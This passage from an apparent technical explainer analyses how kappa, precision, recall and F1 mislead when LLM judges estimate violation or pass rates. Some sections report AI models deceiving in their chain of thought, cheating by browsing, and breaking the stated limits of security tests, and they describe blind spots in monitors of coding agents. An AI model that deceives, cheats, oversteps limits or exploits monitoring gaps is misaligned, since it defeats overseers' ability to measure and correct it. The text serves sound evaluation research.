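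When the true rate is 2%, the trusted labels are 2% positive and the reference judge's labels are 6.7% positive. By chance, both would be positive for 0.02 × 0.067 of the responses and both negative for 0.98 × 0.933, so they would agree on 91.6% of responses. That leaves 8.4 points of possible agreement beyond chance. The judge actually agrees with the trusted labels on 94.9% of responses, which is 3.3 points above chance, so its kappa is 3.3/8.4, or about 0.40. On a balanced golden set, chance agreement is 50% and the judge's accuracy is 92.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.85.

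The table adds a lenient judge, which catches half of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses. All five judges are invented, and their scores are calculated from the formulas.

| Judge | Accuracy at 2% | Kappa at 2% | Accuracy at 50% | Kappa at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 98.0% | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Flags 2% at random | 96.1% | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Near-silent | 98.1% | 0.17 | 55.0% | 0.10 |
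| Lenient | 98.5% | 0.57 | 74.8% | 0.50 |
| Reference | 94.9% | 0.40 | 92.5% | 0.85 |

Kappa is zero for both judges that ignore the responses, and lower for the near-silent judge than for the reference judge, so it fixes the worst failures of accuracy. But it still changes with the share of violations. The lenient judge has the higher kappa when 2% of the golden set are violations, while the reference judge has the higher kappa once the share is a little above 5%. Choosing the lenient judge is defensible for ordinary traffic, where it would report 1.5% and the reference judge 6.7%. On difficult prompts with a true rate of 50%, however, the lenient judge would report 25% and the reference judge 47.5%. An evaluator who chose the judge with the higher kappa on the 2% golden set and then used it on the difficult prompts would have picked the wrong one.

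In 1888, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected Finley's accuracy for chance and got 0.355. Murphy identifies Doolittle's formula with what forecasters now call the Heidke skill score, which for two classes is algebraically the same as kappa. Doolittle didn't recommend it. He thought Finley's real mistake was to average success rates over two very different kinds of forecast, and wrote that removing chance from such averages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

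Some researchers still support kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. They recommend reporting kappa, or a similar chance-corrected score, as the main figure alongside raw agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with experts' preferences, the judges' raw agreement with the experts ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The judges' ranking also depended on the score used. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 came sixth by raw agreement and thirteenth by kappa. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.84 against 0.88).

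Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa for every judge on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about a third, because the experts could prefer either answer or call a tie. At that level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Ties probably account for much of the rest, because raw agreement leaves out the pairs that the experts called ties and kappa appears to include them. Norman and colleagues also say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it, as the fall from 91.6% to 50% for the reference judge shows. Their results are a good reason to distrust an agreement figure reported alone, but the size of the gap is weak evidence about chance. All their tests were pairwise, a setting where Collot and colleagues consider accuracy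 suitable, so the tests don't show which score best picks a judge for estimating rates.

Collot and colleagues object to kappa itself because it measures whether two raters label consistently, while an evaluator with a golden set wants to know how often the judge is right. They also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. This second claim goes too far, since without the correction a judge that never flags anything could score best. But kappa does treat the judge and the trusted labels as interchangeable, which causes trouble when the goal is to estimate a rate. In the reference example, the judge flags 67 responses, including 18 of the 20 violations. If we swap the two sets of labels, there are 67 violations and the judge flags 20 responses, 18 of them correctly. Kappa is 0.40 in both cases, but the original judge reports 6.7% when the true rate is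 2%, and the swapped one reports 2% when the true rate is 6.7%. The original judge shrinks gaps between models to 0.85 of their true size, and the swapped one shrinks them to 0.27.

They also warn that kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well. For the reference judge, it falls from 0.40 at a true rate of 2% to 0.06 at 0.2% (our arithmetic). Norman and colleagues describe the extreme case on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The standard setup always shows the better answer first, so every correct label is "first" and kappa is zero for every judge. After they shuffled the order within each pair, the same 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90. Shuffling doesn't help an evaluator who labels responses one at a time, because the order of the responses doesn't change their correct labels.

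## Why does high precision not guarantee a correct count?

High precision means that most of a judge's positive labels are right, but its count can still be wrong because precision doesn't account for the violations the judge missed. Precision also depends heavily on how common violations are in the test data.

Precision is the first term in the formula for the reported rate, the correct detections, divided by the whole:

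precision = sensitivity · x / (sensitivity · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x))

The table applies this to the reference judge, whose error rates stay the same, on three golden sets of 1,000 responses.

| Violations in the golden set | True positives | False positives | Precision | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 22.0% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% | 47.5% |

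Precision rises because each set has more violations to find and fewer harmless responses to flag by mistake, so we can't compare precision figures from different golden sets. A much worse judge, which catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of harmless responses, would have a precision of 75% on a balanced set, far higher than the reference judge's precision on the 2% set.

Real judges can also lose precision when successes are rarer. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) compares eight automatic judges on 361 desktop-computer tasks, which a strong agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and a weak one (UI-TARS-1.5-7B) both attempted. Measured against human labels, all eight judges were less precise on the weak agent's runs. The precision of the best judge, VAGEN, fell from 94.0% to 88.5%, even though its false-positive rate also fell, from about 11% to about 5%. It wrongly accepted about 14 of the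 strong agent's runs and 13 of the weak agent's, but it correctly accepted about 224 of the strong agent's runs and only about 99 of the weak agent's (counts calculated from the published scores).

If every candidate judge labels the same golden set, prevalence doesn't affect how they rank by precision. Each judge's ratio of true positives to false positives is x / (1 − x) multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), where x is the prevalence, and the first factor is the same for every judge. So the objection by Collot and colleagues that precision depends on prevalence applies mainly to comparisons between golden sets.

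On a single golden set, precision favours judges that seldom flag anything. The near-silent judge from the last section catches 10% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, so its second factor is 100, while the reference judge's is 18. Its precision is therefore higher on any golden set: 67% against 27% when 2% of responses are violations, and 99% against 95% when half are. Yet when half of the responses are violations, its estimate of the violation rate would be about 5%.

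### The count is right when recall equals precision

The judge labels TP + FP responses as violations, and there are really TP + FN of them. Precision divides TP by the first number, and recall (another name for sensitivity) divides it by the second. Dividing recall by precision cancels TP and leaves the ratio of the reported rate to the true rate:

q / x = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) = recall / precision

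Suppose a judge catches at least one violation, and its recall and precision are both measured on the responses being counted. Its count is then too high if recall is greater than precision, too low if precision is greater, and right if they are equal. F1 combines recall and precision without showing which is larger, so an evaluator can't use it to tell whether the count is too high or too low.

At a true rate of 2%, the reference judge has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.269. The ratio of recall to precision is 3.35, so the estimated rate is 6.7%. At a true rate of one third, its precision is also 0.90, so its false positives and false negatives cancel and the count is correct. Above one third, its precision keeps rising, but its count is too low.

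A judge with perfect precision and a recall of 0.4 reports 8% when the true rate is 20%. Every violation it reports is real, but it misses 12 out of every 20. Collot and colleagues published a case involving a judge like this. Such a judge preserves the ratio between two models' rates only if its recall is the same for both. It would then report 4% for a model with a true rate of 10%, but the gap between the two models would still shrink from 10 percentage points to 4.

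Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a check with almost perfect precision in *ScopeBench*. They gave eight models security-testing tasks in which a model could obtain a secret string only by breaking the stated limits of the test, so any model that submitted the string had broken them. The check found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model, but it missed runs in which a model broke the limits and then failed to find or submit the string.

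To catch violations the check missed, Caldwell and colleagues had a language model read the records of the remaining runs. It flagged another 331, which is 23% of the 1,440 runs that had stated limits (our arithmetic). The combined violation rates ranged from 13% to 66%. In a blinded audit, the model missed none of 36 real violations but wrongly flagged some harmless runs, so the combined rates are probably somewhat too high. Caldwell and colleagues point out that the check's own rates are only lower bounds.

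### What a review of flagged responses leaves out

Developers often have people review only the responses that a judge has flagged, because it saves reading. In the original golden set, a reviewer would read 67 responses instead of 1,000, find 18 real violations and calculate the precision correctly. But the judge's two misses are among the 933 responses that nobody read, and the precision would be the same if the judge had missed 200.

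A small sample of the unflagged responses doesn't help much when violations are rare. If the reviewer also read 100 of the 933 at random, there would be about an 80% chance of finding neither of the two missed violations. Finding none would still be consistent with up to 26 missed violations at 95% confidence, and 26 would make the true rate 4.4% instead of 2% (our arithmetic).

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a review of this kind. In a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, a classifier flagged runs in which a model might have cheated by browsing the web, and people reviewed every flagged run. Such a review can remove false positives but can't find cheating that the classifier missed.

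OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has a similar gap, because people mainly review transcripts that it rates at severity 3 or 4. To test how the monitor would handle new kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed each known kind from the monitor's instructions in turn and ran it again. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at 3. Most cases of a new kind could therefore go unreviewed, even if the monitor was precise on the transcripts that people read. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to escalate unusual cases with lower ratings.

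Reviewers may also agree too readily with labels they can see. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of automatic detectors for agent behaviour, one author reviewed 90 runs with the detectors' labels visible. For 67 of them, the author confirmed all the labels in a single step, which the paper acknowledges favours agreement.

Sampling both the accepted and rejected responses gives much more information. *CUA-Universe* (2026) did this for a judge that selects training data for computer-using agents. Of 480 runs that the judge accepted, 475 were complete successes, a precision of 99.0%. Of 480 that it rejected, 25 (5.2%) were also complete successes. The paper calls this 5.2% a false-negative rate, but that term means the share of real successes that were rejected, not the share of rejected runs that were successes. Recall also depends on the share of all runs that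 the judge accepts. By our arithmetic, recall is 95% if the judge accepts half of all runs and 68% if it accepts a tenth. In the second case, the true success rate is 14.6%, but the judge's count would give 10%.

### Working back to the true rate

When an evaluator knows both precision and recall, rearranging the identity gives the true rate:

x = q · precision / recall

For the reference judge at a true rate of 2%, this gives 6.7% × 0.269 / 0.90 = 2.0%. Precision has to be measured on the same traffic as q. If the evaluator used the 95% precision from the balanced golden set, the formula would give 7.1%, which is further from the true 2% than the uncorrected 6.7%.

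The GPT-5 card describes a monitor that OpenAI ran over the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, in conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1% from GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. If those figures applied to the traffic, multiplying each flagged rate by precision and dividing by recall would give true rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, so the monitor's count would be only slightly too high.

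However, OpenAI measured precision and recall on a separate internal dataset of deceptive and honest conversations, and didn't report in the card what share was deceptive. If half was, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. The monitor can't have had that rate on GPT-5 Thinking's traffic, where it flagged only 2.1% of responses. Either the dataset was less than about 10% deceptive, or the monitor had a lower false-positive rate on real traffic than on the dataset. The table shows how much the assumption matters. Its last two rows assume that the monitor keeps the sensitivity and false-positive rate it had on the dataset, so its precision varies with the traffic.

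| Assumption | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (reported rate) | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Precision and recall are the same on traffic | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Error rates are the same, dataset 2% deceptive | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Error rates are the same, dataset 5% deceptive | 4.5% | 1.3% |

We calculated all the corrected rates ourselves. GPT-5 Thinking's rate is less than half of o3's in every row, so the evidence for an improvement is stronger than the evidence for either model's exact rate. The comparison still assumes that the monitor classifies both models' reasoning equally well.

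Sometimes precision and recall are too uncertain to correct a count exactly but still show whether it is too high or too low. One detector in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, for a behaviour the paper calls quiet replacement, had a precision of 75% to 87% and a recall of 50% to 71%. Recall is below precision throughout those ranges, so the detector's count is too low, between 57% and 95% of the real number (our arithmetic). The paper calls its reported shares approximate but notes that they differ far more between models, from 10% to 85%. An undercount of that size couldn't produce such a wide spread unless the detector's errors also differed greatly between models.

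### When the most precise judge gives the worst success rates

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested judges of web agents (models that carry out tasks in a browser). They collected 1,302 runs by four agents and had experts label each as a success or failure. They then compared 12 language-model judges, with precision as the main score and recall and F1 as secondary scores. They also tested the benchmarks' own rule-based checks, which compare an agent's answer or the final state of a website with a stored solution.

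The rule-based checks had the highest precision, at 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%. The most precise language-model judge, which used GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The table gives the success rates measured with each method across all the benchmarks.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
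| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The rule-based success rates differ from the experts' by 8.5 percentage points on average, and the GPT-4o judge's differ by 4.7 (our arithmetic). Both errors have the direction and size expected from the identity. For the rule-based checks, recall divided by precision is 0.67, and their average success rate is 0.67 times the experts'. For the GPT-4o judge, the ratio is 1.19, and its average success rate is 1.18 times the experts'.

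The rule-based checks also put the agents in the wrong order, with Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, while the less precise judge ranked all four as the experts did. The checks undercounted GPT-4o's successes more, reporting only 52% of its success rate compared with 87% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Lù and colleagues illustrate how a check can miss a success with a task that asks for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The check accepts only "Acadia National Park" and rejects a full sentence containing that answer.

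In Lù and colleagues' results, the most precise method gave the least accurate estimates of success rates, although they conclude that judges need higher precision before they are useful for automatic evaluation. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports the same pattern for its own judge, WebJudge, on AgentRewardBench. The version using OpenAI's o4-mini had a precision of 82.0%, but its success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points on average. The rule-based checks differed by 9.8 points, and three judges with precision between 69.8% and 75.7% differed by 5.9 to 8.1 points. The paper attributes the o4-mini version's large gap to overly strict judging and low recall.

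The experts' labels may be too generous, though. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert checked 30 runs from a selected group that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful, and rejected 8 of them. The paper calls this a false-positive rate of 27%, but the expert checked only positive labels, so the figure is one minus the annotators' precision and doesn't show how many successes they missed. If 27% of all the annotators' successes were wrong and they had missed none, the average true success rate would be about 19%. The rule-based average of 17.4% would then be nearly right, and the GPT-4o judge would be much too lenient (our arithmetic). We can't settle this from 30 selected runs, but the comparison between the methods depends on whose labels we trust.

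### When to choose a judge by precision

Precision is a sensible score when each positive label leads to an action. If a platform suspended a user for every violation flagged by the reference judge at a true rate of 2%, 49 of its 67 suspensions would be mistakes. The judge's 95% specificity alone would make it look safe. Precision depends on prevalence, which is useful here because the platform needs to know what share of its suspensions are wrong on its own traffic. It should therefore measure precision on that traffic, not on a balanced golden set.

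Lù and colleagues mainly had training in mind. In rejection fine-tuning, a developer keeps only the runs that a judge accepts and trains a model to imitate them. A wrongly accepted run teaches the model to fail, whereas a wrongly rejected success only leaves less data to learn from. At 70% precision, almost a third of the training examples would be failures. *CUA-Universe* makes a similar case for its strict judge, noting that missed successes reduce the training data but don't inflate the reported score. However, missed successes do lower that score, so a judge that filters training data well can still be a poor choice for measuring a published success rate.

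Recall matters for training too, especially when the agent rarely succeeds. *Agentic Reward Modeling* used different judges to reward the weak agent during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its attempts. On that agent's earlier runs, the judges ZeroGUI and WebRL both had 76.6% precision, but ZeroGUI had 79.4% recall and WebRL only 56.2%. The agent trained with ZeroGUI's rewards completed more tasks than the one trained with WebRL's.

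## Why does F1 change when the positive class is swapped?

F1 measures how well a judge identifies the positive class, and the evaluator chooses which outcome that is. In the original golden set, with 20 violations among 1,000 responses, the reference judge has an F1 of 0.41 when "violation" is the positive class. If the evaluator makes "no violation" the positive class instead, F1 rises to 0.97, although the judge's labels and the error in its count are unchanged.

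The formula shows where the difference comes from:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 leaves out true negatives, so labelling the negative class correctly doesn't directly raise a judge's score. Swapping the classes turns false alarms into misses and vice versa, so the total number of mistakes stays at 51. But the formula now compares those 51 mistakes with 931 correct "no violation" labels instead of 18 correct detections. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, note that the two versions of the score can differ by any amount.

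### What the missing true negatives do

If the evaluator added another 97,020 harmless responses to the golden set and the judge labelled them all correctly, the judge's specificity would rise from 95% to 99.95%, but its F1 would still be 0.41. On the next 1,000 harmless responses, a judge with 95% specificity would raise about 50 false alarms on average, while one with 99.95% would raise about 0.5. F1 doesn't distinguish the two, although specificity largely determines the reported rate when a behaviour is rare.

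Calling this a fatal flaw, as Collot and colleagues do, is too strong when every candidate labels the same golden set. The number of harmless responses is then fixed, so each extra true negative means one fewer false alarm. Powers (2015) discusses this defence in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* and replies that true negatives still affect F1 only indirectly.

The bigger problem on a single golden set is that F1 weighs the two kinds of mistake unequally, and the weights depend on which class is positive. For the reference judge, with "violation" as the positive class, an extra percentage point of specificity raises F1 by 0.053, while an extra point of sensitivity raises it by 0.004, about a fourteenth as much. With "no violation" as the positive class, specificity counts about 51 times as much as sensitivity, compared with 49 times for accuracy (our arithmetic). Yet a point of either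 helps equally to preserve the gap between two models. The evaluator's choice of positive class can therefore change which judge gets the higher F1, even though it has no effect on the count.

### Why document retrieval could ignore them

F1 became popular as a score for search systems, which pick out documents that a user might want from a large collection. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, trace the formula to ecology, where Dice and Sørensen introduced it independently in the 1940s. C. J. van Rijsbergen, a computer scientist, arrived at it again in the 1970s. In *Evaluation*, a chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, he compares the set of relevant documents with the set that the system retrieved and measures how badly they match:

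E = documents in exactly one of the two sets / (relevant documents + retrieved documents)

F1 is 1 − E. Documents that are neither relevant nor retrieved are in neither set, so they drop out.

Van Rijsbergen also derived the score from assumptions about what a searcher wants. His searcher might give up a point of precision for a point of recall, but would be less willing to do so again. The parameter β sets how much the searcher values recall relative to precision, and F1 is the case where both matter equally. He accepted that no pair of precision and recall values is better than another in any absolute sense. His score therefore describes a searcher's satisfaction, and its derivation does not deal with counting.

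Ignoring true negatives makes sense for a searcher, who doesn't care how many irrelevant documents the system left out. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F\*: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, give fraud detection and matching records between databases as examples where the true negatives are also numerous and uninteresting. They contrast these with medical diagnosis, where getting both classes right can matter. Estimating a rate is closer to diagnosis, because the negatives are part of the denominator and every false alarm is a misclassified negative.

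Van Rijsbergen saw the dependence on prevalence too. He warned that on collections with different shares of relevant documents, his measures could show which system satisfied its users more but not which was more effective at retrieval. He also described Swets's work from the 1960s. Swets wanted a score that didn't depend on how readily a system returned documents, and built one from recall and the false-positive rate, but it didn't gain general acceptance. His requirement suits judges fairly well, because how readily a judge gives a "pass" strongly affects the rate it reports.

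Powers credits two series of research competitions, MUC and TREC, with spreading F1 through language processing. By 2015 he thought it virtually impossible to publish in that field or in information retrieval without using F1. Chicco and Jurman cite the example of TargetFinder, a genomics tool that predicts which stretches of DNA interact. Its developers reported only F1, so readers couldn't work out its sensitivity or specificity.

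### The judge that always says "pass"

A judge that passes every response catches all the real passes and wrongly passes all the failures. If the true pass rate is x, its true positives are x of all responses, its false positives are 1 − x, and it has no false negatives. With "pass" as the positive class:

F1 = 2x / (2x + 1 − x) = 2x / (1 + x)

If a judge labels everything "pass" and "pass" is the positive class, its F1 is 0.947 when the true pass rate is 90% and 0.995 when it is 99%. With "fail" as the positive class, the same judge has no true positives, so its F1 is 0.

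Powers found working systems that behaved much like this. The word "water" is a noun roughly 90% of the time, and some systems that label words by part of speech called it a noun every time. For that word they had 100% recall and 90% precision, which gives the same F1 of 0.947. He writes that developers commonly raised their F-scores by replacing a principled statistical method with guessing, so a better system could score lower.

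Like accuracy, F1 can be high for a judge that always gives the common answer, but only if the evaluator makes that answer the positive class. Evaluators who measure violations usually avoid this problem because their positive class is rare. Evaluators who measure pass rates may have it, because "pass" is the natural positive class and many models now pass most of the tasks in a benchmark.

### A lenient judge and a strict one

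In this invented example, two judges mark a model's attempts at 1,000 coding tasks, 900 of which truly pass. The lenient judge correctly labels 99% of real passes but only 30% of real failures. The strict judge correctly labels 90% of both. In the table, pass-F1 treats "pass" as the positive class and fail-F1 treats "fail" as the positive class. The last three columns show what each judge would report for this model and for a weaker model whose true pass rate is 70%.

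| Judge | Pass-F1 | Fail-F1 | Reports at 90% | Reports at 70% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes | 0.947 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Lenient | 0.958 | 0.43 | 96.1% | 90.3% | 5.8 points |
| Strict | 0.942 | 0.64 | 82.0% | 66.0% | 16.0 points |

The strict judge ranks first by fail-F1 but last by pass-F1, behind even the judge that doesn't look at the responses. The lenient judge has a higher pass-F1 than the strict judge because it makes fewer mistakes (79 versus 100) and has more true positives. But 70 of its 79 mistakes are failures that it passed, and the whole set contains only 100 failures.

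Neither judge gives the right rate for either model. For the model with a true rate of 90%, the lenient judge is 6.1 points too high and the strict judge is 8 points too low, so the lenient judge is slightly better for estimating that model's rate alone. For the weaker model, the lenient judge is 20.3 points too high and the strict judge is 4 points too low. The true gap between the models is 20 points, and the strict judge's estimates show four-fifths of it, while the lenient judge's show less than a third.

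When the gap is smaller, the choice is less clear-cut than those fractions suggest. If the second model truly passed 88%, the lenient judge would put the two models in the wrong order in about 26% of runs with 1,000 tasks per model, and the strict judge in about 18%. Even with correct labels, the order would be wrong in about 8% of runs (calculated with a normal approximation). The lenient judge shrinks the gap much more, but its reported rates vary less from run to run because they are close to 100%, which partly compensates for the smaller gap.

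Even if "pass" stays the positive class, the choice of judge can also depend on which model supplied the golden set. The lenient judge has the higher pass-F1 only when more than about 85.5% of the responses are real passes. On a golden set taken from the weaker model, the strict judge would score higher, 0.93 to 0.86.

### Language models that agree too easily

Real judges can be as lenient as the invented one. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 language models on feedback for 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Each model wrote comments to help the students fix their programs, and then all 14 judged every model's comments as valid or invalid. A judge saw the assignment, the faulty program, the proposed fix and the test results, and had to give its reasoning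 before each label.

Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Annotating five of those sets took about 200 person-hours (the sixth came from an earlier study). The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% to 95.4% across the six models. In total, 453 of 5,973 comments (7.6%) were invalid. We calculated these totals from the published counts.

Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but typically fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but recognised the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. Jain and colleagues describe this model as excellent at writing feedback, so writing good feedback and judging it well seem to be different skills.

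We can calculate F1 for a typical judge from this study, assuming 96% sensitivity to valid work and 25% specificity.

| True pass rate | Pass-F1 | Fail-F1 | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.31 | 93.9% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.39 | 85.5% |

When the true pass rate is 90%, the judge has a high pass-F1 and its estimate is less than 4 points off, so an evaluator might see nothing wrong. But for a model that fails half of its tasks, the judge reports a pass rate of 85.5%. It therefore shrinks the true 40-point gap between the two pass rates to 8.4 points.

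Earlier work also found lenient judges, but not all judges are lenient. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated how often a judge would label an answer "correct" when it wasn't following the intended criteria. The share was well above half for most judges, including 99% for Llama 2 70B and 87% for Mistral 7B, but only 19% for JudgeLM-7B, a model trained for judging. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an untested judge is lenient and subtract a few points from its pass rate. Even in the Singapore study, the largest error by a single judge was an undercount. People rated 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while one judge rated 75.2% valid.

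The obvious remedy is to take the judges' majority vote, which had a maximum error of 14.8 points across the six human-labelled models. Much of that error came from the 9.7% of labels that were missing or in the wrong format, and it fell to 4.8 points after Jain and colleagues repaired most of them. They reduced it to 2.8 points with a "minority veto", which marks a comment invalid if at least four of the 14 judges do.

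The veto still recognised only 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. Its count was good mainly because its mistakes happened to cancel. Given that rate and its sensitivity of 95.5%, false positives and false negatives balance when about 94% of comments are valid, which is close to the true figure for five of the six models. If only half of a model's comments were valid, the veto would label about 82% of them valid (our arithmetic). Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels, and acknowledge that this choice requires them.

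Their other proposal estimates the true rates from the reported rates. For each model and judge, they write the reported rate in terms of the model's true rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, using the same formula as for q. With 14 models and 14 judges, this gives 196 reported rates and 42 unknowns. They search for the values that best fit the reported rates, with a penalty for departing from any human labels. Without human labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. With labels for five models, the method estimated the sixth to within 1.2 points on average.

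The result is good, but the test was easy because the six true rates were so similar. Ignoring the judges and guessing each model's rate from the average of the other five would have missed by 2.3 points on average (our arithmetic). The method also assumes that a judge has the same error rates on every model, which the veto's results cast some doubt on. If the veto had made errors on GPT-4 at its overall rates, it would have overestimated GPT-4's rate by about 5.4 points. Its largest reported error was only 2.8 points, so the judges probably did better on GPT-4's mistakes than on those of other models. None of the 14 judges is newer than 2025, and Jain and colleagues leave tasks other than code feedback to later work.

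### How wrong a count can be at a given F1

Two judges can both have an F1 of 0.8 for violations but report very different rates. If the first has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67, it finds every violation and adds half as many false ones. If the second has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, it misses a third of the violations and adds no false ones. The reported rate divided by the true rate equals recall divided by precision, so the first judge reports 150% of the true rate and the second reports 67%.

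These are the two extremes for an F1 of 0.8. The lower one equals F1 / (2 − F1), and the upper one is its inverse. Hand and colleagues proposed the lower one, which they called F-star, as a more readable replacement for F1. F-star is the share of responses that are both real violations and labelled as violations, out of all responses that are either. It always ranks judges in the same order as F1. We used the formula to calculate the range of possible counts in the table.

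| F1 | Lowest possible count | Highest possible count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 43% of the true number | 233% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 150% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 122% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 111% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 102% |

So F1 does limit the error in the reported rate, and the limit is useful for a rare behaviour. At a true rate of 2%, an F1 of 0.8 keeps the reported rate between 1.3% and 3%. For a common outcome, the limit is much looser in percentage points. At a true pass rate of 90%, a pass-F1 of 0.947 allows any reported rate from 81% to 100%. Both limits apply only to the set on which the evaluator measured F1, because the same judge would have a different F1 on a set with a different true rate.

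As with accuracy, a judge can have the same high F1 on two models and still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one model breaks a policy in 20% of responses and another in 40%, and a judge has an F1 of 0.8 on each. If all its mistakes on the first model are false alarms and all its mistakes on the second are misses, the judge reports a violation rate of 30% for the first and about 27% for the second. The model with half as many violations looks worse, though this is again a worst case.

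### What happens when developers tune a judge for F1

Some judges give each response a probability of being a violation, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the response counts as one. Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 on labelled data. Lipton and colleagues worked out where that threshold lies, assuming that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 40% of the responses given a probability of 0.4 are violations.

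F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged violations, divided by the number of real violations plus the number of flagged responses. Flagging one more response that has probability p of being a violation adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. This raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1, so the best threshold is half of the highest F1 that the judge can reach. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) also proves this relation. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5, and it falls as the judge becomes less certain.

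In an invented example, a calibrated judge gives 100 of 1,000 responses a 0.9 probability of being a violation, 200 a probability of 0.4, and the rest 0. On average, 90 + 80 = 170 of the responses are violations, a true rate of 17%.

| Responses flagged | Real violations among them | F1 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 at 0.9 | 90 | 0.67 | 10% |
| All 300 at 0.4 or above | 170 | 0.72 | 30% |

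The developer who maximises F1 flags all 300 and reports 30%. A threshold of 0.5, which maximises accuracy, gives 10%. Neither is close to 17%, which the developer could have obtained by averaging the probabilities instead of applying a threshold.

The best threshold also depends on the other responses in the set, an effect Lipton and colleagues call the batch observation. Suppose a second model also has 100 responses at 0.9 but only 50 at 0.4, so its true rate is 11%. Flagging only the top 100 gives an F1 of 0.86. Half of that is 0.43, which is above 0.4, so the 50 uncertain responses stay unflagged. A developer who tuned the threshold separately for each model would report rates of 30% and 10%, when the true rates are 17% and 11%. Fixing the threshold at 0.36, half the best F1 for the first model, would give 30% and 15%, a gap still two and a half times the true one.

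In the extreme case, the judge cannot tell responses apart and gives each the same probability of being positive. Lipton and colleagues prove that it then maximises its expected F1 by flagging every response as positive, however rare positives are. At a true rate of 2%, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.039, while flagging 2% at random gives 0.02. The same judge would maximise its accuracy by flagging nothing, so it would report a rate of 100% if tuned for F1 and 0% if tuned for accuracy.

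On a small golden set, a threshold may look best only by luck. If the judge is uninformative and the true rate is 2%, a threshold that flags a single response has a 2% chance of catching a violation. On fewer than about 2,450 responses, that one hit gives a higher F1 than flagging everything (calculated from Lipton and colleagues' formula). A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to tune, but repeatedly rewording its instructions until F1 stops rising is much the same thing.

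### Macro-F1 removes the asymmetry but still depends on prevalence

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, one for each choice of positive class. Swapping the classes swaps the two scores, so their average stays the same. Chicco and Jurman mention macro-F1 as a way to avoid F1's asymmetry, though they describe it as biased and far from standard practice for two-class problems.

Macro-F1 gives a low score to the judge that labels everything "pass". One of that judge's two F1 scores is always 0, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5. At a pass rate of 90%, it scores 0.47, the lenient judge 0.69 and the strict judge 0.79, which is the right order for comparing models.

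But both F1 scores in the average still depend on the true rate, as Collot and colleagues point out. The reference judge has a macro-F1 of 0.69 on the golden set with 2% violations and 0.92 on one with 50%. Macro-F1 even ranks the lenient judge ahead of the strict one when more than about 96% of the responses are real passes (our arithmetic). An evaluator whose golden set came from a very strong model would then choose the lenient judge, which reports less than a third of any gap.

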